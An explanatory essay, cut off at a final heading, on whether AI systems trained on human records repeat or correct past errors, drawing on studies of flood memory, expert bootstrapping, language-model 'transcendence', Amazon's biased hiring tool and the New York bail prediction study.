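# Using recorded human experience to inform AI decisions, and the risk of entrenching past errors

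## What it takes to learn from a recorded mistake

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from what people have written, decided and measured. These records of past experience include doctors' notes, court rulings, accident reports and flood marks on walls. The essayist Venkatesh Rao points out that computers now capture far more data from any human activity than the people taking part could absorb or pass on. A system that learns from these records might stop people from repeating their errors, but it might also repeat the errors itself, since the records contain mistakes as well as lessons. The outcome depends largely on why people repeat mistakes.

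### Why mistakes recur

In a 2023 essay for The Conversation, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives several reasons why people repeat mistakes. People forget. They also suffer from what he calls "myopia": they know about a past event but fail to see that it bears on the present one. And when something goes wrong, they often look away from the embarrassment instead of working out the cause, so they remember nothing useful. A better archive would do little to prevent some other mistakes, which he attributes less to memory than to situations that were too complex to think through or that people misread.

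*How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) provides unusually long-run evidence on forgetting. It examined where people founded 1,293 settlements in what is now the Czech Republic over nine centuries, during which there were seven extreme floods. For about 25 years after a flood, founders chose higher ground. In the next generation, new settlements went back down to roughly the height above the river that had been usual before. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka infer that the memory of a flood lasts about as long as its eyewitnesses live. They concede that the founders may instead have remembered the floods and decided that daily access to water was worth a disaster once in several generations. The settlement data cannot separate the two explanations, and the difference matters here because a reminder would have helped the founders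 only if they had forgotten.

*The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters*, a modelling study of flood risk in Dresden, estimates that public awareness of the risk decays at about 4% a year. At that rate it halves in about 17 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.04), compared with 7 to 10 years in earlier literature. Modelled awareness had fallen almost to zero by 2002, when the city had its first flood in more than half a century.

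Sandberg's example of myopia is Napoleon, who should have noticed that his march on Moscow resembled the failed attempt by Charles XII of Sweden about a century earlier. But Napoleon may have seen the likeness and explained it away. According to a memoir from his own headquarters, whose reliability another writer disputed, he told his officers in the summer of 1812 that they would not repeat Charles's folly. Soon afterwards he was arguing that the Swedish expedition had failed because it lacked a man capable of making it succeed.

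The evidence that people avoid examining their failures is weaker than commonly believed. In 2019 the psychologists Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach reported that people learn less from failure than from success, because failure threatens the ego and makes them stop paying attention. Their participants guessed which of two unfamiliar symbols stood for an animal, were told whether they were right, and then chose which of the same two symbols stood for a lifeless object. Those told they were wrong scored about 20 percentage points lower on the second question than those told they were right.

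Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, found a flaw in the scoring. A participant who learned nothing and answered in line with the first guess would get a correct mark after "right" and an incorrect mark after "wrong". Suppose people learn the symbol half the time under either kind of feedback, and otherwise answer in line with their first guess 70% of the time. The score after success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%, and the score after failure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65%. The 20-point gap appears even though everyone learned equally well. Spiller then ran the task with no feedback and assigned the labels "success" and "failure" at random afterwards. The "success" group scored 86% and the "failure" group 11%.

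That experiment does not settle the question, and neither does research on feedback at work. *Learning from failure feedback for subsequent task performance* describes studies in which news of failure improved later performance, impaired it or made no difference. People may well avoid looking at their mistakes, but nobody has shown how much this explains why they repeat them.

### Five steps from event to action

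Sandberg separates storing information from remembering it. A computer can easily fetch a file from a known place, but remembering means noticing a similarity without being asked to look for one. Remembering is only part of what it takes for a past mistake to change a present decision. Someone has to record the event, identify its cause, find the record again, recognise that it applies to the current case, and act on it.

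A family whose water pipe bursts in January while they are away can fail to learn from it in five ways. They may write nothing down, so that two years later nobody can say which pipe it was. They may have the plumber's invoice, but it reads "burst pipe replaced" and leaves out the cause, which is that someone had turned off the heating to save money. The invoice may give the cause but sit in an old email account under a name nobody remembers. They may be able to find the invoice in a minute but not think of the burst pipe when they lock up a grandmother's empty flat in a later winter, because they are thinking about burglars. Or one of them may mention the pipe, and they still leave the heating off because warming an empty flat for three weeks costs money and their taxi is waiting.

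Institutions can lose lessons when events are not commemorated or records of them don't survive. Europe had sixteen major floods in 1342 and 1343, but only the Magdalena Flood stayed in public memory. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* explains that German towns put up flood marks and plaques for that flood, whereas nobody in Prague did so for the Candlemas Flood. The surviving archives also cover rich, central regions better than others. A reader who took the record at face value would badly undercount the floods.

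Organisations with plenty of records can still fail to learn from them. *How do organisations learn from projects?*, a study for the Project Management Institute, started from the view that the problem is usually not collecting project data but understanding what went wrong and why. For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), researchers interviewed software engineers in a high-reliability organisation, the kind that people expect to excel at managing failure. They found that learning was often informal and ad hoc. Time pressure, gaps in documentation and staff turnover got in the way, and failures recurred even though the engineers broadly followed the prescribed process. *Why Do Lessons Learned Often Fail?* repeats a stock phrase among people who run lessons-learned reviews, that the lessons "were observed, but not learned", meaning that someone identified them but nothing changed.

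Specialists in industrial safety have long described learning from accidents as a sequence of this kind. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of European guidelines, lists reporting, analysis and planning corrective action among the necessary steps. Most of the literature has concentrated on analysis, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace-safety agency, but that may be the wrong step to concentrate on.

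*Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) reports a survey of 303 Dutch safety professionals about four stages of learning. 65% thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% that it planned remedies well, 51% that it carried them out well and 38% that it evaluated them well. Because each stage needs the output of the one before, the paper multiplies these figures (0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.076) and estimates that organisations use under a tenth of what they could learn. By the same calculation, perfect investigations would raise the figure only to about 12% if the other stages stayed the same.

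The exact number deserves little weight. It rests on the opinions of people who often run the process themselves, and multiplying the stages assumes that success at one has no bearing on success at the next. The chemical industry scored higher than most other sectors at each of the first three stages, which suggests that organisations that do well at one stage tend to do well at the others. If the same firms did well at every stage, the whole sequence could work in as many as 38% of firms. Visits to three companies are more informative. Staff applied remedies locally and hardly ever passed the reasons on, so other parts of the company with the same underlying cause did not benefit. Planned actions got lost among all the others. None of the evaluations seen on these visits covered whether a remedy had prevented further incidents.

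Building the lesson into a device avoids most of these problems. Sandberg's examples include the microwave oven that switches off when its door opens, which works even if nobody remembers the reason for it. For the family with the pipe, the device would be a thermostat that can't be set below five degrees. But designers take such care mostly where the danger is obvious, as with missile launches and cutting machines. Many ordinary decisions have no such safeguard, so somebody or something has to remind people of the lesson.

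### How an AI system uses a record

A present-day AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input such as an X-ray image into an output such as a diagnosis. The function has a very large number of adjustable values, which are set by training. A program feeds the model an example, compares its output with the answer supplied for that example, and shifts the values slightly to bring the output closer to the answer. It repeats this many times. Robinson's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of Harari's book on information networks, describes the medical case as repeatedly matching images with confirmed diagnoses.

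A language model goes through the same procedure with text, learning to predict the next word, or part of a word, in passages that people wrote. Developers then refine it for particular tasks in a phase called post-training. Recent improvements increasingly depend on this phase, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news summary of an international scientific assessment. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, such as running searches, editing files or sending messages.

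Such systems can use a record, such as a hospital's old wrist X-rays, in three ways. Suppose each X-ray comes with the decision of the doctor on duty to treat a fracture or send the patient home. One way is imitation, which means training a model to produce those decisions. If the doctors regularly overlooked a certain kind of hairline crack, the model will learn to overlook it too.

The hospital may also know which patients came back in pain and turned out to have a broken wrist after all. Training on the outcomes of past decisions is called outcome-based learning, and it allows the model to choose differently from the doctors. It can do so only where someone recorded the return visit. A patient who went to another hospital, or put up with the pain, looks the same in the data as one the doctor was right to send home.

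Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When a decision is needed, the system searches the stored records for similar cases and gives them to a doctor or to a language model drafting advice. If an old note on a similar wrist incorrectly reads "no fracture", the search returns that note, and whether the later correction comes with it depends on how the hospital filed the correction.

None of these methods covers all five steps. Retrieval handles the finding and some of the recognising. It comes closest to the system Sandberg hopes for, which would point out unwelcome similarities unprompted, though he expects such a system to raise many false alarms. Outcome-based learning can help with causes, but it picks up whatever tended to accompany bad results, whether or not it produced them. Imitation includes no check on whether the past decision was right. All of these methods depend on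 somebody having made the record. People still have to act on the result, except where they have handed that step to an agent.

Sandberg is ambivalent. He writes that AI systems repeat human biases even when their builders try to prevent it. They also make kinds of mistakes that people have not learned to watch for, and people tend to trust technology too much once it works well.

### Three kinds of error in a record

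The harm a faithful copy does depends on the kind of mistake it copies. Random slips are the mildest because they are independent, which means they differ from person to person and tend to cancel out. If a hundred people weigh the same parcel and each misreads the dial a little, some high and some low, the average will be close to the true weight.

If a scale reads 200 grams too heavy, the average of a hundred readings is also 200 grams too heavy. A shared error of this kind about a matter of fact can look like well-founded consensus for decades. Until the middle of the twentieth century, mothers commonly put infants to sleep on their backs. The paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended putting them on their fronts in his best-selling childcare manual from the 1956 edition until 1985. His reasoning was plausible, since a baby on its front seemed less likely to choke on vomit, and early research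 appeared to support the advice. *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, an article on a different medical controversy, recounts the episode as a warning about advice that rests on clinical judgement alone.

Putting infants to sleep on their fronts was a lethal mistake. Later studies compared infants who had died suddenly with infants who had not. *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* reports that, after adjustment for other factors, these studies found the odds of sudden death to be 2.3 to 13.1 times as high for front-sleepers as for back-sleepers. In 1992 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to put infants to sleep on their backs, and *Implementation of Safe Sleep Practice Recommendations for Infants in Inpatient Wards* records that sudden infant deaths then fell significantly.

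The correction to advice on infant sleeping position was in print before 1992, but a reader could easily have missed it. *Informal knowledge transfer in the period before formal health education programmes* counted 37 articles on sudden infant death in seven English nursing journals between 1985 and 1992. Only four of those published before 1992 mentioned sleeping position, and their interpretations of the evidence were uncertain. If an AI system had read everything available in 1988, the right answer would have been in only a small minority of its sources.

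A moral error is a mistake about what is right or whose interests count. For centuries, laws and respected authors treated slavery as legitimate. Measurement alone does not expose such an error. Infant deaths showed that the advice on sleep was wrong because everyone already agreed that those deaths were terrible. A plantation's accounts could accurately list every death and punishment, but a reader who thought enslaved people did not matter would see nothing to correct.

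Any of these errors can become entrenched, meaning that it is repeated in a way that makes it harder to notice or correct. Repetition alone does not entrench an error. If a clerk copies a wrong figure, the next clerk can still catch the error by checking the original. The error becomes entrenched if the office throws the original away, or if every department works from the same copy, so that their figures never differ.

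Harari distinguishes systems that correct themselves, as science often does, from systems that lack the means to do so. Robinson's review in Philosophy Now places AI in the second group if it supersedes every other source of information, because an AI system cannot detect what information it lacks. The advice on infant sleep took decades to change, and it changed because researchers had evidence from outside the childcare manuals about which infants had died and in what position they had slept.

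## Which errors survive when a model copies past decisions

A model that copies people's decisions can make better decisions than they did. Psychologists found this in the 1960s using a simple weighted sum. The model does better because it drops some of the people's mistakes, but it keeps others and makes them more consistently than the people did.

### A formula that beats the expert it copies

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Of the 29 resulting formulas, 25 matched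 the diagnoses better than the psychologist each one copied.

The formulas' ratings matched the diagnosis slightly better than the psychologists' did, even though the formulas were based only on the psychologists' own opinions. The average correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The formulas did better because they always rate the same scores the same way, whereas a tired or distracted psychologist may rate them differently on different days. Researchers call the technique judgemental bootstrapping.

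Goldberg gives an equation for the gain:

gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best formula predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ is how well the copied formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings. G is how closely the two formulas agree. C measures any real insight in the ratings that a weighted sum cannot express. The copy gains accuracy by being consistent (the part before the minus sign) and loses accuracy by leaving out that insight (the part after it). For the typical psychologist, the gain was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07, and the loss was 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05.

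Copying does not improve G. If a psychologist relies too heavily on a score that means little, a formula copied from the psychologist's judgments will too. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a formula copied from judges with "common misconceptions" about a piece of information will misuse it in the same way.

His own data support this. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average reached only 0.33, because the averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. Both fell well short of 0.46, the highest correlation possible from any weighting of the same scores. If each psychologist had misjudged the scores in a different way, averaging 29 of them should have brought G close to 1. It rose only from 0.68 to 0.72, so the psychologists shared most of their errors about the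 scores.

*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) found that formulas that copied experts' decisions beat unaided experts in eight of eleven published comparisons, tied in two and lost in one. It also describes a 1917 study in which Hughes had corn judges rate 500 ears of corn, as they did each spring to predict the crop. The judges largely agreed with one another, and a formula fitted to their ratings reproduced them closely. But the formula correlated only weakly with the actual yield because, like the judges, it gave too much weight to the length of the ear. In a later study, 15 psychiatrists predicting which of 40 patients would become violent treated suspiciousness as a warning sign, although it had no relationship with the assaults that followed.

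Greater consistency can do harm when decisions are biased. Armstrong gives the example of journal reviewers, who tend to be biased against surprising findings. He writes that researchers with such a finding should hope that reviewers are unreliable, since an inconsistent reviewer will eventually accept one.

It is also doubtful how much expertise these formulas capture. In a test reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Dawes and a colleague replaced the experts' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each score was supposed to point. On Goldberg's patients, the random formulas averaged 0.30, against 0.31 for those copied from the psychologists. Equal weights did better than either, at 0.34. Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining it. If so, a copy mostly inherits the expert's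 choice of evidence, including any mistakes in that choice.

### Imitating many people at once

A language model copies a great many people, and they disagree. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, set out when such a model can outperform all of them. Suppose that experts f₁ to fₖ answer questions, and that R(f) is the average score someone earns for their answers. A model f̂ trained on the experts' answers achieves "transcendence" if

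R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

so it has to beat the best of the experts and not just the average one.

A model that perfectly imitates a group of experts gives each answer as often as they did, so its score is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's. The improvement comes from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how a trained model picks among possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the model gives an answer to which it assigns a 30% probability 30% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always gives its likeliest answer, which is the one the experts gave most often.

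Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained models to predict the next move in records of online games between players rated no higher than a set ceiling. The models were given no board positions or rules. Those trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero, which made them almost always choose the move they rated most likely. A weak player often plays sensibly until one bad blunder, and different players blunder in different places, so a blunder is seldom the most likely move. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions.

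The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is roughly a 1,500 player who makes random slips, but that random slips don't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. The better players probably shared the same weaknesses. Their moves did vary less than those of weaker players, though the comparison covers only positions that came up often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

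### Three ways to outdo the sources

Voting is only one way a model can outperform the people it copies. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three, called denoising, selection and generalisation, each of which depends on a different condition. To test them, the researchers took a large network of real facts and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could already know the answers. They then had simulated experts write short paragraphs about this fictional world.

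Denoising cancels out individual experts' errors the way a majority vote does, so it requires those errors to be independent. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the experts' paragraphs. The model was right more than 80% of the time when it gave its most likely answer, but only about as often as a single expert when it sampled answers at a temperature of 1.

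So few knowledgeable experts were enough because the others made different mistakes. On any given fact, about 20 of the 100 gave the right answer, and the other 80 were spread across so many wrong answers that none was likely to get 20 votes. The right answer could therefore win without a majority. But a shared error can also win without a majority, as it would have if 30 of those 80 had believed the same falsehood.

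Selection can work even where most people share a misconception, if people who know a subject write about it more than people who don't. Suppose 90 people hold the same false belief and write one passage each, while ten specialists know better. If the specialists write ten passages each, correct passages outnumber false ones by 100 to 90. If they write only five each, the false passages are in the majority, by 90 to 50. In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert correct knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was close to perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, and it fell as they wrote more about other subjects.

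The advice on infant sleep would have been a hard case for selection, since even articles on sudden infant death seldom mentioned sleeping position.

Generalisation means answering a question that none of the experts could. For example, one expert may know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, and the model must work out where the book's author was born. It can do this only if it has learned from examples to combine facts. A newer and larger model got 34% of such questions right, against 20% for simple guessing strategies, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The experts in this test never stated anything false, however, so the result doesn't show whether combining facts can expose an error. If the record gave the wrong author, a model that reasoned correctly from it could still give the wrong birthplace.

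### When most of the record is wrong

The power of voting is easy to calculate. Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101 ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101. Three such judges would reach only about 65%, so most of the gain comes from numbers.

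If 60% of the doctors in the wrist X-ray example overlook the hairline crack because they all learned to read X-rays the same way, a model that always gives the most likely answer will overlook it every time. Without the model, a patient with the crack would have a 40% chance of seeing a doctor who would spot it, and a second opinion might reveal that doctors disagree. A second reading by the model would give the same result as the first.

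Always choosing the doctors' most common answer raises accuracy from 60% to 98% when their errors are independent, but lowers it from 40% to zero when most of them share the same error. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would restore the 40%, but would also bring back the random errors. The model can't use the recorded decisions alone to distinguish the two situations, because in both about 60% of the doctors give one answer and 40% give the other. Finding out which group was right requires evidence from outside those decisions, such as which patients came back with a broken wrist.

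### Amazon's hiring tool

A company that trains software on its past hiring may repeat past errors without knowing it. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes one such case. From 2014, a team at Amazon built 500 models for different jobs and locations to help rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

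Dastin attributes this to the male majority among the résumés but does not report exactly what the models learned to predict. The prediction target matters because a male majority alone need not produce a bias. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires one in ten of each. The word "women's" would then not help predict who got a job, so training a model to predict hiring should not lead it to penalise the word. The model would learn the penalty if recruiters had turned down women more often than similar men. But software that scored applicants by their resemblance to past recruits, 90 of them men and ten of them women, could also penalise the word, even though the past hiring decisions had been fair.

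Amazon's engineers edited the programs to ignore the words they had noticed. But the models used some 50,000 terms, and the engineers could not rule out that they would separate men from women in other ways. The models favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. A shared error is hard to remove by hand when so many other details in the record reflect it.

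Amazon's hiring software failed partly because of bias, but also because it often recommended unqualified people and its results were close to random. That makes it a poor example of a system that faithfully copied the past decisions it learned from. No one showed that a woman lost a job because of it. Amazon said its recruiters never used the software to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

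### How far language models share human errors

Nobody can count how many of the texts a modern language model has read support each answer, so researchers look for shared errors in models' answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by their makers, 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula for averaging correlated estimates, 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), consulting all three is worth about as much as consulting 1.2 independent models, though Spiro gives 1.3.

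The correlation does not prove that the models share misconceptions, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. A better sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

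Spiro also asked whether the models got their biases from people. He calculated how much the models overestimated on each topic, then did the same for the Metaculus community's forecasts on questions settled before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.87, and Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But each set contains only five numbers, one per topic, and the result narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The correlation also depends heavily on technology, where the models and the community both overestimated by 25 percentage points. Without that topic, which had 16 questions, the correlation falls to about 0.55. For questions settled after ChatGPT's release, it was −0.28, though the change could easily be due to chance.

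Spiro tested whether people were absorbing the models' biases by checking whether the community's forecasts moved towards the models' after ChatGPT's release. On 179 questions open at the time, they did, but they were also moving towards the truth, and after allowing for that he found no significant influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Spiro warns that language models will amplify the errors people already make, but he didn't test that in this study.

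In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that models already amplify human biases, citing several studies in which models showed a bias more strongly than people do. Voting could be part of the reason, since choosing the most common answer can turn a leaning among 60% of writers into the answer a model always gives, but they do not trace the cause. Their paper is a commentary on other people's experiments, and one of the three owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from models.

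In one study they cite, researchers gave several widely used models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, without mentioning race. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to low-status jobs, to convict them and to sentence them to death. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models described them positively. Marin-Llobet and colleagues accept that post-training reduces the biases a model states openly, so some errors common in the record do not survive. But they argue that it leaves hidden biases in place, and that these often get worse in newer models.

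Some biases can't be inherited from past human decisions. Language models tend to prefer text written by language models to text written by people. In simulated selection tasks, models have also developed preferences among invented social groups whose members were equally good. Cleaning the training data would not remove these errors.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also give evidence that people pick up a model's biases, contrary to what Spiro found on Metaculus. In hiring experiments, people who worked with a moderately biased system followed its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. The results may differ because the hiring participants had the system's recommendation in front of them, while the Metaculus forecasters were experienced, had track records to protect and may never have consulted a model.

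## Learning from outcomes instead of decisions

In the wrist X-ray example, return visits can expose even a mistake that every doctor makes. Suppose they all send home patients with a certain hairline crack, and a third of those patients return within weeks with a worse fracture. A model that predicts who will return learns that patients with the crack often do, so the hospital can start treating it even though no doctor in the record did.

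The doctors' mistake was detectable because the record showed what happened to the wrists they left untreated. If they had instead put every such wrist in plaster unnecessarily, hardly anyone would have come back, and the record would look the same as if the plaster had helped. Outcomes therefore make too little caution easier to detect than too much. The hospital also has to know already that plaster heals cracks, because the model's data only includes untreated cases of this kind of crack.

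### The New York bail study

Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies this decision because it depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Researchers don't need to estimate the effect of detention, since a person in jail can't skip court. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear. The paper calls that failure "crime", so its headline figures on crime in New York measure missed court dates.

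The researchers had records of all arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. About 758,000 cases involved a decision on release. They set aside about 203,000 of these for a final check and split the rest at random, using 80% to build the model and 20% to test it. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

The model used about fifty facts that judges also had, covering the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It was not given race. It consisted of decision trees, each of which sorted defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone had missed court before. Training added the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The sum of the trees' outputs gave a probability that the defendant would miss court. Given one released defendant who missed court and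 one who didn't, the model rated the first as riskier about 71% of the time.

Judges released nearly half (48.5%) of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. The judges may have made a mistake, or they may have thought jail so harmful that they reserved it for even riskier people. To find out which, the researchers needed to know how risky the detained defendants were, but they could not learn this from the record.

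### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a past decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. It affects training as well as testing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the effect on training formally. A model trained on such data estimates P(Y | X, D = 1) instead of P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y for someone with characteristics X. D = 1 means that a person's decision allowed the outcome to be seen. For bail, the model therefore estimates the risk among people whom a judge considered safe enough to release.

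Kleinberg and colleagues addressed part of the problem by comparing judges. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, judges heard similar cases on average but released different shares of defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer.

Out of 1,000 typical defendants, the most lenient judges would release 829 and the next group 763. The outcomes of all 829 are known, so the researchers could hypothetically detain 66 of them, starting with those the model rated riskiest, and count how many missed court dates this would have prevented. They could then compare that number with the reduction the stricter judges achieved by detaining 66 more people of their own choosing. This method doesn't require guessing what detained people would have done, because the model only removes people from a group that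 judges released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls it contraction and applies it to data from health care and insurance as well as criminal justice.

Only a third of the extra defendants whom the stricter judges jailed were among the 12% the model rated most dangerous, though all would have been if the judges had started with the riskiest defendant and worked down. The rest came from across the range of predicted risk, including low-risk people whom the judges jailed while releasing others at high risk. This pattern shows that the judges were ranking defendants badly, since a general reluctance to use jail would not produce it.

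The comparison could still be unfair to the stricter judges if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting warning signs absent from the data and had already detained the people the model would have misjudged. In that case, a model trained only on the lenient judges' releases should predict too few missed court dates among people released by the stricter judges. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this and found that the predictions matched what happened.

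### How much the model might gain

Contraction can only add to the defendants the judges detained. To estimate what would happen if the model ranked everyone, including people the judges had jailed, the researchers assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. On that assumption, the model could keep the share released at 73.6% and cut missed court dates by 24.7%, or leave missed court dates unchanged and reduce the share detained from 26.4% to 15.4%, a fall of about 42%. The journal version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), gives almost identical figures of 24.7% and 41.9%.

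These gains are simulated, and no court used the model. The calculation assumes that judges would follow every recommendation, but real judges can override an algorithm, which could improve or worsen the results. The assumption about detained defendants could also be wrong. The researchers give the example of a gang tattoo that judges can see but that isn't in the data. If judges always jail young people with the tattoo, the young people they release will make all young people look safer than they are.

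To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed the worst case, that everyone detained by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. The estimated reduction in missed court dates fell to 58.3% of its original size, and the estimated reduction in detention fell to 44.2%. That still leaves about 14% fewer missed court dates, or about 19% fewer people in jail. The estimate holds up because most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their behaviour is on record. The evidence that judges jailed people needlessly is weaker because it depends more on the assumption.

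Other checks support this result. The model outperformed each of the 25 judges with the most cases. When the researchers trained it on the years up to 2012 and tested it on early 2013, the gains were at least as large. In a simulation using national data on 151,461 felony defendants, the model could either reduce the rate of missing court or being rearrested by 18.8% or reduce detention by 24.5%. A standard logistic regression, a much simpler formula, also improved on the judges' decisions, though the elaborate model's gains were about 25% larger. Much of the improvement therefore came from predicting outcomes, and less came from the sophistication of the method.

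A model that predicts missed court dates might do worse on other things judges care about, so the researchers checked several. Ranking people by their risk of missing court would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%. Black and Hispanic people would have made up 90.1% of those jailed, compared with 88.9% under the judges. When the researchers capped the number of detainees from each group at the judges' level, the model kept almost all of its advantage. They could not check for concerns about a defendant's job or family, which the data left out. They also warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing, where judges consider not only the risk of reoffending but also remorse and deterrence, which no data set measures.

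### What the judges got wrong

The researchers then built a second model to imitate the judges. They trained it on the same facts to predict who would be jailed, without any information about who missed court. Like Goldberg's formulas, which imitated psychologists, it did better than the people it imitated. The table compares this model with the actual decisions of the second most lenient fifth of judges and with the model trained on outcomes. All three start from the people whom the most lenient judges released.

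| Who chooses the extra detainees | Fall in missed court dates from detaining 6.6 points more | Extra detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| The model that imitates judges | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| The model trained on outcomes | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

A model trained to imitate judges achieves half the reduction in detention that the outcome-trained model does. It improves on the judges by ignoring everything about a defendant that the data leave out, such as demeanour and clothing. If judges had drawn useful information from those things, a model without them should have done worse than the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges give weight to impressions that don't help to predict who will come to court. Averaging over many judges doesn't explain the result, since models that each copied a single judge also beat the judges. The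 study has no data on demeanour or clothing, however, so it can't show which impressions misled them.

Imitating the judges could not produce the other half of the improvement, which required correcting the weight they gave to the recorded facts. The researchers think judges gave too little weight to prior criminal record. The missed court dates revealed this error, which a model of the judges reproduces because the judges largely shared it.

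### Cases on which every expert agreed

Comparing judges works only where they disagree, and some kinds of defendant are never released. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. Even lenient judges provide no outcomes for such defendants, so a model trained on released defendants has to extrapolate from people accused of other crimes.

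They propose relying on the experts' judgment in such cases. A model first predicts what the experts would decide. If the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5%, the experts' prediction is added to the training data as if it were an observed outcome. The murder suspects, for example, would be recorded as people who would have missed court or committed a crime.

The researchers tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 a year. Staff decide which calls to investigate. The data include outcomes, meaning whether a child was later placed outside the home, only for the calls staff investigated. Adding the staff's verdicts to the training data made little difference on the real data, because staff confidently dismissed few kinds of call. The researchers then altered the data so that staff dismissed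 many more calls and were always right to dismiss them. A model trained only on observed outcomes did very badly on the dismissed calls, and a test confined to calls with known outcomes didn't reveal this. Adding the staff's verdicts fixed the problem.

That success was built into the test, because the altered data made the experts correct whenever they agreed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave for later work the case where experts agree because they share a misconception. Their method would then record the shared error as an outcome, and anyone using the data would take it for a real event. This could entrench the error more firmly than training a model to imitate the experts, where the data at least labels their judgments as decisions.

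### A misleading stand-in for the outcome

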